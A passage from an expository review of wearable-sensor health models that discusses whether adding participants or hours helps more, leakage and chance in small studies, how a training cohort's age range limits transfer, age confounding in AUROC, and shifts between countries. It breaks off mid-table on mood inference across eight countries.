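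Extra days of data are useful even when participants are scarce, because they make each person's average a better measurement of that person. If the correlation between one day's values and another's is 0.5, then 50% of the variation in one-day averages reflects lasting differences between people. This rises to 88% for seven-day averages, 93% for 14 days and 97% for 28 days, so most of the benefit comes in the first week or two. Personalised models are an exception, because they need to learn how one person changes over time, and other people's data can only partly replace that person's own.

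A study planner can turn this into a rule of thumb. If recruiting a person costs c_p and recording that person for a day costs c_d, a fixed budget buys the most precise average at

m = √[(c_p / c_d) × (1 − r)/r]

days per person. With r = 0.5 and a recruitment cost 100 times the daily cost, the best length is ten days. With r = 0.05 it is about 44 days.

### Experiments that separate people from hours

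To find out whether a model benefits more from additional participants or from more hours of data per participant, researchers have to add data both ways and compare the results at the same total number of hours. Hoddes, Bijamov and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition* using ExtraSensory, a public dataset of phone motion recordings from 60 people during daily life. After removing examples with missing data, they had 286,140 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 1,589 hours. They pretrained models to fill in hidden stretches of the signal and tested them on people who had contributed no training data.

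In one series of runs, the researchers enlarged the training set by adding participants, each with all of their recordings. In the other, they pooled everyone's recordings and drew increasingly large random samples, so nearly every participant was included from early on and contributed more data as the samples grew. Each series covered every combination of six amounts of data, nine model designs with 1 to 63 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), three learning rates and five divisions of the data, for 1,620 runs in total.

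The error on new people followed a power law,

L = a × D^(−b)

where D is the number of training hours and b measures how quickly the error falls. Across the five divisions, b was between 0.044 and 0.052 when the data grew by adding people, and between 0.015 and 0.020 when it grew by adding hours from everyone. Hoddes and colleagues describe this as a roughly threefold difference. On average, doubling the data cut the error by about 3.2% if the new hours came from new people and by 1.2% if they came from the same people.

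Both series end with the same full dataset, so the curve for adding people is steeper partly because it starts from a higher error. In ExtraSensory, four people contributed about 100 hours of data in total. In the first division, the fitted equations give an error of 0.0463 for 100 hours from that few people and 0.0425 for 100 hours spread over the whole training group, a reduction of 8%.

These exponents describe how well a model fills in gaps in motion signals, not how well it predicts health. Accuracy on three labelled activity datasets also rose with more pretraining data, but the researchers did not fit separate exponents for people and hours for that accuracy. An experiment with 60 people also cannot show whether the advantage of adding people persists at 60,000.

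Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues at Google reached a different conclusion with a much larger cohort in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024). They trained the Large Sensor Model, a predecessor of SensorFM, on minute-level data from 165,090 people who wore a Fitbit Sense 2 or Pixel Watch 2. They drew ten five-hour windows from each person and kept 20% of the people for testing, which left 6.6 million hours for training. Their "subject-scaling" runs added people along with all their windows, while their "sample-scaling" runs drew windows at random from everyone.

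For the same total number of hours, data from fewer people with more hours each gave similar results to data from more people with fewer hours each. Narayanswamy and colleagues inferred that the number of hours drives the gains, but they recommended increasing both the number of people and the hours from each, because each person can provide only a limited number of hours. The similar results support a weaker conclusion, that in this experiment an hour from someone new helped about as much as another hour from someone already included.

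Hoddes and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because theirs used raw motion signals and up to 18 activity classes, while Google's used minute-by-minute summaries and eight classes. The amount of data per person may also explain part of the difference. ExtraSensory averages almost 4,800 recordings per person, which at r = 0.1 would be worth only about ten independent ones, so concentrating data in a few people is very wasteful. Google's main dataset had only ten windows per person, worth about five at the same r, so the number of people could make much less difference in its experiment.

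One further run of the Large Sensor Model counts against the idea that hours alone drive the gains. The researchers added 33 million hours from 78,569 of the same people, an average of 420 more hours each, and the errors did not improve:

| Task | Error with 6.6 million hours | Error with 40 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Filling random gaps | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Filling a one-hour gap | 0.26 | 0.27 |
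| Forecasting the next hour | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Narayanswamy and colleagues suggest that the gap-filling task may not benefit from more data, and that the uneven spread of the extra hours may have upset a carefully balanced dataset. Gains had already slowed by about 10 million hours, so adding new people might not have helped either. Progress stopped even earlier on the labelled task of telling eight activities apart, where accuracy rose from 51.5% after pretraining on 5,000 hours to 68.8% after 500,000 hours, and was 68.5% after 6.6 million.

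An earlier study, *Assessing the State of Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables* (Haresamudram, Essa and Plötz, 2022), found that far fewer people were enough. It compared seven pretraining methods on Capture-24, a dataset of wrist movement from 151 people in everyday life. It pretrained each method on data from 1, 6, 13, 33, 67 or all 135 of the people available for training, then used the resulting encoders on nine smaller labelled datasets.

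A single person's data usually gave worse results than data from several, and adding people generally helped up to about half of the group. The methods differed widely, however:

- Two methods that learn by spotting distortions in a signal or predicting its continuation gained little beyond a quarter of the people.
- SimCLR, which learns to match two distorted copies of the same window, did much worse on wrist datasets with only one or six people.
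- Two related methods that also compare distorted copies hardly changed as more people joined.
- An autoencoder, which compresses a window and then rebuilds it, did best on four of the nine datasets when it had seen only one person.

Haresamudram and colleagues also kept all 135 people and varied the number of two-second windows, up to about 4.1 million in the full training set. Most methods did at least as well with a random tenth of the windows as with all of them, though the method that predicts a signal's continuation kept improving until nearly all the windows were used. A tenth is still around 3,000 windows per person, so the result fits the expectation that windows from one person soon become repetitive.

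The levelling-off after a few dozen people is harder to interpret. The target datasets mostly contained everyday activities, gym exercises and laboratory tasks, and 33 people may already show most of the ways people walk or sit. Hoddes and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models were too small to benefit from more data. They recommend at least 30 million parameters, and one of the seven methods used a network with only 1.5 million. SensorFM's developers have since varied both model size and the number of people, so this explanation can now be checked.

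### SensorFM from 5,000 to 5 million people

Narayanswamy and colleagues pretrained SensorFM in four sizes, from 139,000 to 111 million parameters, on data from 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million people. They froze the 16 resulting encoders and fitted probes to each for the same 35 tasks, 20 with a yes-or-no outcome and 15 predicting a quantity. The table gives the mean AUROC for the yes-or-no tasks, with the mean correlation for the quantity tasks in brackets.

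| People in pretraining | 139,000 parameters | 933,000 parameters | 7.3 million parameters | 111 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.664 (0.386) | 0.687 (0.426) | 0.690 (0.453) | 0.634 (0.314) |
| 50,000 | 0.663 (0.390) | 0.681 (0.435) | 0.712 (0.522) | 0.692 (0.480) |
| 500,000 | 0.663 (0.371) | 0.681 (0.423) | 0.710 (0.536) | 0.746 (0.608) |
| 5,000,000 | 0.663 (0.402) | 0.682 (0.427) | 0.716 (0.559) | 0.752 (0.612) |

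The smallest model's AUROC did not improve with a thousand times as many people. The largest model did worst of all with 5,000 people and best with 5 million. With 5,000 people, it memorised its training data, and its error in filling gaps for new people was 1.08. Always filling in the average would have given an error of about 1, because the developers had scaled every feature to a variance of 1. These results support the argument that small models can make a dataset look larger than necessary, although SensorFM's inputs and tasks are very different from those of the Capture-24 study.

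Narayanswamy and colleagues emphasise the results of enlarging the model and the dataset together. Along the diagonal of the table, the mean AUROC rises from 0.664 to 0.681, 0.710 and 0.752, and they take this steady improvement as a sign that their method has not yet reached its limit. But in the last step, the larger model accounts for 0.036 of the 0.042 gain, and the extra 4.5 million people for only 0.006. For the largest model, the same 4.5 million people raised the mean correlation by only 0.004. The paper gives no margin of error for these averages, so part of such small differences could be chance. The gap-filling error did fall measurably, by about 5%, but the health predictions hardly improved.

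Individual tasks improved by very different amounts between the smallest model, pretrained on 5,000 people, and the largest, pretrained on 5 million.

| Task | Measure | Smallest model, 5,000 people | Largest model, 5 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | correlation | 0.716 | 0.920 |
| Body-mass index | correlation | 0.445 | 0.809 |
| HbA1c | correlation | 0.137 | 0.293 |
| Triglycerides (a blood fat) | correlation | 0.088 | 0.269 |
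| Currently working | AUROC | 0.763 | 0.912 |
| Hypertension diagnosis | AUROC | 0.698 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | AUROC | 0.688 | 0.763 |
| PHQ-8 depression score of 10 or more | AUROC | 0.661 | 0.726 |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | AUROC | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| Treatment for a sleep disorder | AUROC | 0.611 | 0.649 |

The largest model scored highest on 33 of the 35 tasks. It predicted age and body size very well, but its HbA1c predictions explained less than 9% of the variation between people (0.293² = 0.086).

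Some of the improvement in predicting disease may come from better estimates of age and weight, which a user could type in. Narayanswamy and colleagues compared SensorFM with a model that received only age, sex, body-mass index and ethnicity. SensorFM performed better on 24 of 30 tasks. For some outcomes, including insulin resistance and a cardiovascular diagnosis, outperforming the demographic model could require the largest encoder. Adding the demographic data to SensorFM's inputs helped the largest encoder less than the smaller ones on 33 of the 35 tasks, which suggests that it already captured much of this information from the sensor data.

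Pretraining on more people does not remove the need for labelled participants. When the developers fitted probes to only a small fraction of the labelled participants, the simple demographic model often did better than SensorFM, but SensorFM overtook it as they added more labels. The developers also had AI agents write and test more than 30,000 candidate prediction programs. Nearly all the best programs compressed the embeddings to between 50 and 100 numbers, probably because there were too few labelled participants to fit anything more detailed.

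The SensorFM results cannot show whether the number of people or the number of hours matters more, because the two increased together. The developers used about 2 million hours of data from 5,000 people and 2 billion hours from 5 million people, so every dataset had about 400 hours per person.

The total amount of data is unclear. Narayanswamy and colleagues sampled ten weeks from each of the 5 million people, or up to 50 million person-weeks. They also report 2 billion hours, which is about 12 million person-weeks, or 17 days per person. Gaps in wear and the removal of mostly empty days may explain the difference. The paper's headline figure is more than one trillion minutes, but 2 billion hours is 0.12 trillion minutes, and even ten complete weeks from everyone would be only 0.5 trillion. The headline figure may count each minute once for each sensor, but Narayanswamy and colleagues do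 not explain it. It is safer to describe the dataset as 5 million people with up to ten weeks each.

The test participants also limit what the experiment can show about transfer. They were all American Fitbit users, so the tests could not detect any improvement for users in other countries. The tests would also largely miss benefits for rare kinds of user. For example, a random 5,000 people from the pretraining cohort would include only about 100 aged 80 or over. A larger sample would include many more, but the labelled cohort has too few people of that age to show whether adding them helps. Half a million people may be enough to cover the typical American Fitbit user but too few to cover others.

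### Why small studies look too good

Most wearable health models come from studies far smaller than Google's, and small studies often report accuracy that their models will not reach with new users. A common cause is leakage, where information about the test data gets into training, for example because the same people are in both. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial on testing health models, calls splitting the data by person "subject-wise" and splitting it by individual record "record-wise".

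A record-wise split is misleading because windows from the same person are correlated. If a person has 100 windows and a developer randomly puts 80% of them in the training set, each test window has about 80 similar windows there from the same person. If the outcome is a diagnosis and the study has ten people, a model only has to memorize ten diagnoses. The problem is worst with few people. In the experiment by Saeb and colleagues, the gap between the two kinds of split was widest with only two people.

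Overlapping windows make the problem worse. UCI HAR, one of the datasets on which Hoddes and colleagues tested their models, consists of 2.56-second windows that each share half their signal with the next. A record-wise split of such data would put parts of the same recording in both the training and test sets. Leakage can also occur when the data are split by person. If developers try many features or settings and keep those that score best on the test people, the final score is too high.

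Splitting the data by person does not solve every problem, as Little points out in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. A different split changes the reported score but not what the model can learn from the data. Suppose the five patients in a study walk more slowly than the five healthy participants because they are older. However the ten people are divided, a model can learn to detect slow walking and score well on a subject-wise test by doing so. Recruiting older healthy people and younger patients would help separate the effects of age and disease, whereas collecting more windows from the same ten people would not.

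Chance and selective attention inflate the results of small studies even without leakage. Suppose a method identifies a condition correctly in 70% of people. In a test on 20 people, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. If ten teams each run such a test, the best result will be around 86% on average. With 2,000 people per test, it would be below 72%. Readers who mostly hear about the best results will therefore overestimate methods tested on few people. Even if a model is right about all 12 people in a test, its true error rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

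Small samples are still common. In *Wearable Technology and Machine Learning for Prediction of Performance-Based and Patient-Reported Outcome*, Milbourn, Lai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies that used wearables to predict patients' questionnaire answers or results on physical tests. The samples ranged from 6 to 2,001 people, with a mean of 188. Without the largest study, the mean was about 81. Sixteen of the 18 studies tested their models only on people from the same recruitment pool as the training data.

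AUROCs in the review ranged from 0.56 to 0.92. Milbourn and colleagues warn that small samples can exaggerate accuracy by letting a model fit its training data too closely. The review's perfect scores, 100% accuracy in identifying which patients responded to a treatment, came from a study of Barth syndrome, a genetic disease so rare that large samples are hard to recruit. In a study of fatigue in patients with neurodegenerative and immune diseases, the best accuracy was 53% on new people and 56% when the model had been trained on other data from the same people, both close to guessing.

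One of the reviewed studies also tested fatigue prediction on a different population. Accuracy was up to 96% in healthy people, but a model trained on the healthy participants reached only 68% in cancer patients. That model used only heart rate and skin temperature because the two datasets shared no other features, so the drop reflects fewer inputs as well as different people. Larger studies can also score lower because they tend to include a wider range of ages, illnesses and habits, which makes the task harder. A lower score in a large study may therefore be closer to what users will experience.

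## How the age range of the training cohort limits a model

Adding participants improves a model mostly for people who resemble them, and users often differ from participants in age. Ustad, Logacjov and colleagues (2023) note in *Validation of an Activity Type Recognition Model Classifying Daily Physical Behavior* that developers typically build and test activity models on young, healthy adults. Children and older people produce different signals, and the same signal can mean different things at different ages.

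### What age changes in the signal

Arteries stiffen with age, which changes the shape of the pulse wave. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, and part of it reflects back from vessels further along. In young adults, the reflection usually arrives late enough to form a second, smaller bump after the main peak. Waves travel faster in stiff arteries, so the reflection merges with the main peak and the second bump fades. An algorithm trained on a young cohort may still count older adults' heartbeats well, but if it estimates blood pressure or fitness from the shape of the pulse, it will be applied to shapes that were rare in its training data.

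The time between heartbeats varies less in older people, as long as the heart keeps its normal rhythm. Software that treats low variability as a sign of stress could therefore mistake a relaxed 75-year-old for a stressed one. Extra beats and atrial fibrillation, both more common in old age, make the time between beats vary more. Older adults also usually get less deep sleep and wake more often. If they lie still while awake, a watch that relies on movement may record them as asleep.

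Older people tend to walk more slowly and take shorter steps. Magistro, Brustio and colleagues report in *Validation of the ADAMO Care Watch for step counting in older adults* (2018) that few step counters had proved accurate at such speeds. A counter that accepts only acceleration peaks above a set threshold, like the one by Small and colleagues, can miss gentle steps. People who use a walker keep their hands on the frame, so a wrist sensor has little arm swing to detect.

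Medication use also differs with age. In the test data of Erturk and colleagues, 1.8% of people aged 35 or under took calcium-channel blockers, a group of blood pressure drugs, compared with 13.5% of those over 50. Some of these drugs also slow the heart. Young children have a faster resting pulse than adults and move in short, erratic bursts.

### Inside and outside the training ages

A model interpolates when it predicts within the range of its training examples, and extrapolates when it predicts beyond that range. Suppose the usual walking speed of healthy people, in metres per second, follows the invented curve 1.40 − 0.00015 × (age − 30)². A developer measures the walking speed of people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 and fits the straight line 1.55 − 0.0045 × age.

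| Age | True speed | Fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.385 | 1.370 | −0.015 |
| 50 | 1.340 | 1.325 | −0.015 |
| 60 | 1.265 | 1.280 | +0.015 |
| 70 | 1.160 | 1.235 | +0.075 |
| 80 | 1.025 | 1.190 | +0.165 |
| 90 | 0.860 | 1.145 | +0.285 |

The line's predictions of walking speed are off by at most 0.02 between ages 30 and 60, but by 0.285 at age 90. If a watch used the line to warn people who walk more than 10% slower than expected for their age, a typical healthy 80-year-old would get a warning, because their speed is 14% below the line. The error at older ages would remain even with data from another million people aged 30 to 60, and tests on new people in that age range would not detect it.

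A decision tree would make a different mistake, giving everyone over 60 roughly the speed of a 60-year-old, which is about 0.24 too fast at age 80. The tree and the line give nearly the same predictions at the ages the developer measured, so the training data offer little basis for choosing between them.

Age matters because it correlates with changes in the signal. If a model does not use age as an input, a fit 80-year-old who moves like a 60-year-old may be well represented in its training data, while a frail 60-year-old may not be.

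Patients can fall far outside the range of the data used to train a fitness model. Dosis, Syversen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies that used everyday wearable data to estimate VO2max, the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, in *Exploiting Unsupervised Free-Living Data for Cardiorespiratory Fitness Estimation*. The two largest studies, with more than 11,000 people each, used data from Fenland, a British cohort aged 35 to 65. In one, women's mean VO2max was 37.4 millilitres per kilogram per minute (standard deviation 4.7), and men's was higher.

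Across the review's patient studies, mean fitness was 19.2, almost four standard deviations below the mean for Fenland women. A model trained on Fenland data would therefore have to extrapolate for the patients whose fitness is most important for surgeons to know. The two studies of patients awaiting surgery had only 38 and 49 participants.

### Activity detection in children and older adults

Zi, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Machine and Deep Learning for Detection of Moderate-to-Vigorous Physical Activity*, reviewed 40 studies that used accelerometers to detect activity at least as demanding as brisk walking. They compared accuracy and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (another name for positive predictive value):

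F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision)

In studies of preschool children, accuracy ranged from 53.7% to 88.4%. Judging by the review's tables, the low figure appears to come from a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues, in which 24 children wore a custom-built sensor on the arm in the laboratory and in daily life. The high figure appears to come from a 2018 study by Trost and colleagues, in which 11 children wore sensors on the hip and wrist in a laboratory. The children in both studies were about five years old, so the range mostly reflects differences in sensors, algorithms and settings.

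Even when a model is trained on children of the right age, the setting in which the training data were collected can make a large difference to its accuracy. *Device-based measurement of physical activity in pre-schoolers* (Ahmadi and Trost, 2022) cites earlier results for models trained on preschoolers in the laboratory, which classified activities in everyday life with 60.2% accuracy at the wrist and 64.4% at the hip. Models trained on preschoolers' everyday activity reached 80.6% and 85.9%, more than 20 percentage points higher at each site.

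Zi and colleagues also state that models trained on adults misclassified children's activity, with a mean F1 difference of −5.7%, but the study they cite does not support this because it included no adults. Trost, Wong and colleagues (2012) developed and tested the networks in *Artificial Neural Networks to Predict Activity Type and Energy Expenditure in Youth* on 100 participants aged 5 to 15. The review's figure may compare averages from separate studies of children and adults, which would not measure how well a model trained on adults works on children.

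For people aged 60 or over, Zi and colleagues report a mean F1 of 72.3% in their results and 77.9% in their discussion, both below the 85.8% for younger adults. Mean accuracy hardly differed, at 89.9% and 91.7%. One possible reason is that F1 depends on how common the activity is. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If moderate activity makes up 20% of the recording, F1 is 80% and accuracy is 92%. If it makes up only 5%, F1 falls to 58% and accuracy rises to 94%, although the detector is the same.

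The review's average for older adults also can't show whether models trained on younger people fail to transfer, because the review groups studies by the age of their participants, regardless of what data the models were trained on. One of the six studies in the older group covered people aged 20 to 89.

The definition of moderate activity depends on age, because everyday tasks demand more effort from less fit people. In *Assessing Moderate to Vigorous Physical Activity in Older Adults*, 35 people with a mean age of 73.7 wore a Garmin watch and a research accelerometer on the hip. The watch recorded a median of 50 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day. The hip device recorded 7 minutes with the usual adult threshold and 32 with a lower threshold recommended for older people. The two devices' step counts agreed closely. A model trained with the usual adult threshold would not count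 some movement that is hard work for an older person as moderate activity, which is a concept shift.

### Moving a model from young adults to old ones

Ustad and colleagues tested transfer directly in 18 people aged 70 to 95 (mean 79.6). The participants wore accelerometers on the lower back and thigh while they walked, stood, sat and lay down in and around their homes. A chest camera filmed their legs, and two raters labelled the video frame by frame, producing 12.6 hours of labelled data.

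The researchers compared a model trained on 22 healthy young adults with one trained on those adults plus the older participants. They tested the second model on each older person in turn, leaving that person out of training.

| Result in people aged 70 to 95 | Trained on young adults | Trained on both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 91% | 94% |
| Accuracy, without walking aids | 92% | 95% |
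| Accuracy, with walking aids | 87% | 93% |
| Walking detected, without walking aids | 92% | 96% |
| Walking detected, with walking aids | 77% | 93% |

The model trained on young adults made its worst error on people who used walking aids, which its overall accuracy does not show. It missed 23% of their walking and classified one 100-second walk with a walker as cycling. A step counter that first detects windows of walking, such as the one by Small and colleagues, would not count the steps in any window it missed. The model also classified more than 20% of lying as sitting, typically when people rested their head on the arm of a sofa.

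Only five participants used walking aids, so the 77% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 66% to 89%). They were also older than the rest (mean age 85.8 versus 77.2), so the study can't separate the effect of the aid from that of age. Part of the improvement may come from training on data from the same study, with the same instructions and kinds of rooms.

Allahbakhshi, Röcke and Weibel (2021), in *Assessing the Transferability of Physical Activity Type Detection Models*, compared 33 younger adults (mean age 29) with 30 older ones (mean age 72), who wore sensors in five places on the body. Adding older people to the training data raised accuracy on older participants by 4 percentage points when the researchers used only recordings in which both groups followed the same set of activities. The gain was 10 points when they also included real-life recordings, and 16 points when they tested on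 real-life recordings alone.

The 4-point gain is the better estimate of the effect of age. In the real-life recordings, the younger adults chose their own surroundings while the older adults used an assigned area, so the larger gains there also reflect the difference in surroundings. Even the 4-point gain may come partly from training on nearly twice as many people. All the older participants were healthy and could walk and run unaided, so the effect could be larger in frail people.

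A model trained on older people can classify their movements almost as well as a model trained on younger people classifies theirs. In *Age Differences in Estimating Physical Activity by Wrist Accelerometry Using Machine Learning*, Mardini, Bai and colleagues (2021) built separate models for adults aged 20–50, 50–70 and 70–89, using recordings of 253 people doing up to 33 everyday tasks in a laboratory. Across the three groups, their best method recognised walking-type activity with F1 scores of 0.942 to 0.964 and moderate activity with scores of 0.846 to 0.875. Scores were slightly lower in the oldest group, perhaps because older participants departed from the instructions more often and wore the device more loosely. The researchers didn't test any model on another age group, so their results don't contradict the transfer losses in the other two studies.

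Step counters can also benefit from adjustment for older users. In *The Validation of a Pocket Worn Activity Tracker for Step Count*, researchers filmed 20 older adults doing everyday tasks. With settings optimised for older people, a pocket tracker had a mean absolute error of 9.3%, lower than those of three comparison systems, including a Fitbit. *A Smartwatch Step-Counting App for Older Adults* reports that developers of earlier smartwatch algorithms used only data from younger adults.

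### Age as a shortcut

Many illnesses become more common with age, so a model that can estimate age from sensor data can rank people well by disease risk without detecting any sign of illness.

Wearable models estimate age well. Erturk and colleagues report an average error of 2.9 years for Apple's PPG model, 3.7 years for its behaviour model and 2.5 years for the two combined. Some of the behaviour model's inputs come from algorithms that already use the wearer's age and sex, which makes the task easier. The developers had also chosen the behaviour model's design from nine candidates by comparing how well each predicted age, which favoured designs that capture age.

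A small example shows how much this can raise the AUROC. Imagine 1,000 younger people, 20 of whom have a disease, and 1,000 older people, 200 of whom have it. A model gives every older person a higher score than every younger person. Within each age band it has only a weak ability to detect the disease, with an AUROC of 0.60. The pooled AUROC combines four kinds of pair:

| Person with the disease | Person without it | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
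|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Younger | 200 × 980 = 196,000 | 100% |
| Older | Older | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | 60% |
| Younger | Younger | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | 60% |
| Younger | Older | 20 × 800 = 16,000 | 0% |

The model ranks 303,760 of the 391,600 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.78, above the 0.60 within each band. Even if it could not detect the disease within either band, its pooled AUROC would still be 0.73.

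A clinic that sees only older patients would get an AUROC of 0.60. If the disease were equally common in both age bands, the pooled AUROC would fall to 0.55, because ranking patients by age would be no better than chance. Age is still a legitimate predictor of risk when the target population has a similar age mix and the same link between age and disease. But the pooled AUROC does not measure how well the sensors detect illness, because it also reflects differences in age.

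Apple's results for calcium-channel blockers fit this pattern. The table gives the AUROC for identifying people who take the drugs.

| Test group | Take the drug | Behaviour model | PPG model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all ages | 9.0% | 0.770 | 0.786 |
| Women, all ages | 4.7% | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| 35 and under | 1.8% | 0.682 | 0.659 |
| 36 to 49 | 5.9% | 0.749 | 0.732 |
| Over 50 | 13.5% | 0.715 | 0.727 |

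Both models did 2 to 13 percentage points worse within each age band than among men or women of all ages. They still did much better than guessing, so they had learned something besides age.

For heart failure, the behaviour model scored 0.830 in men and 0.802 in women, but only 0.618 in people aged 33 or under. Erturk and colleagues suspect that the model relied on demographic information. But the youngest group had only about 29 cases, and the model scored 0.815 in the oldest group. The PPG model scored 0.889 in the oldest group, slightly higher than in men or women of all ages, so relying on age cannot explain most of its performance in that group.

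### Comparing with age, sex and body mass index

A sensor model is useful for estimating risk only if it improves on a model that uses just the wearer's age, sex and body mass index. Google made this kind of comparison for SensorFM. Sex and body mass index belong in the comparison because, like age, they affect disease risk and can be inferred from sensor data. Apple's behaviour model, for example, distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.999.

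A baseline that uses only demographic information can be hard to beat. In *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026), demographic information alone gave AUROCs of 0.665, 0.720 and 0.776 for three outcomes based on blood markers. Adding wearable features barely changed the results for the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol. For some other outcomes, standard wearable statistics made predictions of the exact value worse. This can happen when a model has too few labelled participants to distinguish useful features from noise.

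The clearest comparison uses three models with the same training group and the same test group. One model uses demographic information, one uses sensor data and one uses both. The sensors' contribution is the improvement from the demographic model to the combined model. If the AUROC were 0.79 with demographics, 0.80 with sensors and 0.81 with both, the sensors would have added only 0.02, despite the sensor-only model's strong result.

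Apple's baseline was harder to beat because it combined age, sex and body mass index with averages of the behaviour measures. The behaviour model did better than this baseline on 39 of 47 medical history and medication outcomes, with a median gain of 0.017 across those 39. The baseline did better on the other eight, including osteoporosis, cancer and heart disease, which are all strongly related to age.

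Developers should make the same comparison within age bands, where age can contribute much less. Apple's published figures do not isolate the effect of age. The baseline's AUROC for heart failure was 0.824 overall and between 0.560 and 0.593 within age bands, as one would expect if it depended on age. But it was also low among men (0.632) and women (0.597), even though both groups included all ages, so something besides the loss of age information must differ between the overall and subgroup results.

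A model can perform almost as well in older people as in younger ones. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) reports that a model using both medical records and sensor data had an AUROC of 0.764 in people under 50, 0.755 in those aged 50 to 65 and 0.742 in those over 65. The model also beat both comparison models in every age group.

### One model for all ages or several

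For adults, the evidence favours training one model on a wide range of ages. Allahbakhshi and colleagues trained a model on both age groups' set activities and real-life recordings, and it was 80% accurate on older people, compared with 81% for a model trained only on older people. The more accurate of Ustad and colleagues' two models learned from young and old adults together, although they argue for age-specific models because the two relied on different features. Mardini and colleagues found that the most useful features ranked similarly across their three age groups, which also suggests that adults of different ages have much in common.

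Training a separate model for each age group divides the data, and the oldest group is usually the smallest. SensorFM's labelled cohort, for example, has far too few people aged 80 or over to train a disease model on them alone. A shared model can learn what is common to all adults from younger people and use the few older participants to learn what differs in old age.

The case for separate models is stronger in young children, because the labels can differ. Researchers measure intensity in METs, multiples of the energy a person uses at rest. The studies reviewed by Zi and colleagues set the threshold for moderate activity between 2.8 and 3.9 METs, and both extremes come from studies of children. Pooling such data without relabelling would teach a model contradictory definitions. *Predicting physical activity energy expenditure, types, and intensity* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes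 a model built only for ages 6 to 18, using data from 120 participants who each did 13 tasks. That range still includes both small children and nearly grown adolescents.

Developers can also let a shared model treat the same signal differently at different ages. In a logistic model, this means adding age and its product with a sensor feature z:

log-odds = b + w × z + a × age + c × (z × age)

The weight on z is then w + c × age, so a slow resting pulse can count strongly towards fitness at 25 and hardly at all at 75. The developer still needs labelled data from people across the whole age range to estimate c. Without it, the formula extends the trend in younger people to older people, as the straight line did for walking speed.

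## What happens when a model moves to another country

Moving a model to another country changes many things at once. People there may keep different hours, do different work, have different illnesses and see doctors more or less often. Participants in the new study may also be older than those in the training data, or wear a different device. Any of these differences can reduce the model's accuracy.

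### What a country stands for

| What differs | Example | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Routines, work and climate | People walk more and sleep less | Covariate shift |
| The purpose of a behaviour | Cycling is transport in one place and exercise in another | Concept shift |
| Disease rates | Diabetes is twice as common | Prevalence shift |
| Health care | Doctors diagnose a smaller share of the people who have a disease | Concept shift |
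| Answers to questionnaires | People describe the same mood or state of health in different words | Concept shift |

Daily routines can differ a lot between countries. Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, applied the same software to wrist recordings from several countries. Median daily steps were 10,105 in a Chinese cohort, 7,938 in UK Biobank and 6,639 in an American survey. Median estimated sleep was 6.0 hours in the Chinese cohort and 6.9 in UK Biobank. The cohorts differ in age and recruitment, so these aren't national averages, but a model trained on British recordings would have to handle many more active days and short nights in China.

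The same behaviour can also mean different things in different countries. Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, give the example of cycling, an everyday way to get around in Aalborg, Denmark, that may be only a form of exercise in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. A model trained on Mongolian data to classify cyclists as keen exercisers would misclassify Danish commuters.

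Labels taken from medical records depend on how many cases doctors have diagnosed, which can differ between countries. Suppose 20% of people with a certain movement pattern have diabetes in two countries, and doctors have diagnosed 90% of these cases in the first country and 50% in the second. The records will show diabetes in 18% of these people in the first country and 10% in the second. A model trained on the first country's records will estimate a risk of about 18% for this group in both countries. It will seem to overestimate risk in the second country, even though 18% is closer to the true rate than the recorded 10%.

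Questionnaire labels depend on how people choose between answers. Suppose mood follows the same bell curve in two countries. If people in one country call their mood "negative" when it is more than one standard deviation below average, 16% of reports will be negative. If people in the other use the word only for moods more than two standard deviations below average, 2% will be. The negative reports in the second country also describe worse moods, so correcting for prevalence alone would not fix the model.

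Differences in the answers a questionnaire offers can make health data hard to compare, even between countries that share a language. To compare self-rated health, Wang and colleagues had to match a British questionnaire with two positive answers ("excellent" and "good") to an American one with three ("excellent", "very good" and "good"). They counted all of these as good health, but an American who ticks "good" has passed over "very good" and may feel less healthy than a British person who ticks "good". Activity labels are also hard to compare. Assi, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing*, point out that people may record a brisk walk as "walking" in one country and as "sport" in another where many people walk for fitness.

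### Inferring mood in eight countries

Meegahapola and colleagues ran one of the few studies to collect phone data in many countries using the same protocol. Between September and November 2020, 678 university students in eight countries installed an Android app. About 20 times a day, the app asked what they were doing, where they were, who they were with and, on a five-point scale, how they felt. The students completed 329,974 reports.

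The app also recorded steps, location, nearby WiFi and Bluetooth devices, screen use, notifications and time spent in each type of app. The researchers calculated 105 features from the ten minutes around each report. They then trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, to separate negative moods from neutral and positive ones.

The paper's abstract gives AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.98 for models trained and tested in the same country. Those models were partly personalised, with half of each test student's reports included in the training data. The researchers balanced this split by student and mood, not by date, so a model could be tested on one report after training on another from the same afternoon. Scores are much lower for new users, who contributed no training data.

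The table gives the AUROC in each test country. The third column of scores averages the results of the seven models that were each trained in one other country.

| Test country | Students | Partly personalised, trained at home | New users, trained at home | New users, trained in one other country | New users, trained in all seven others |
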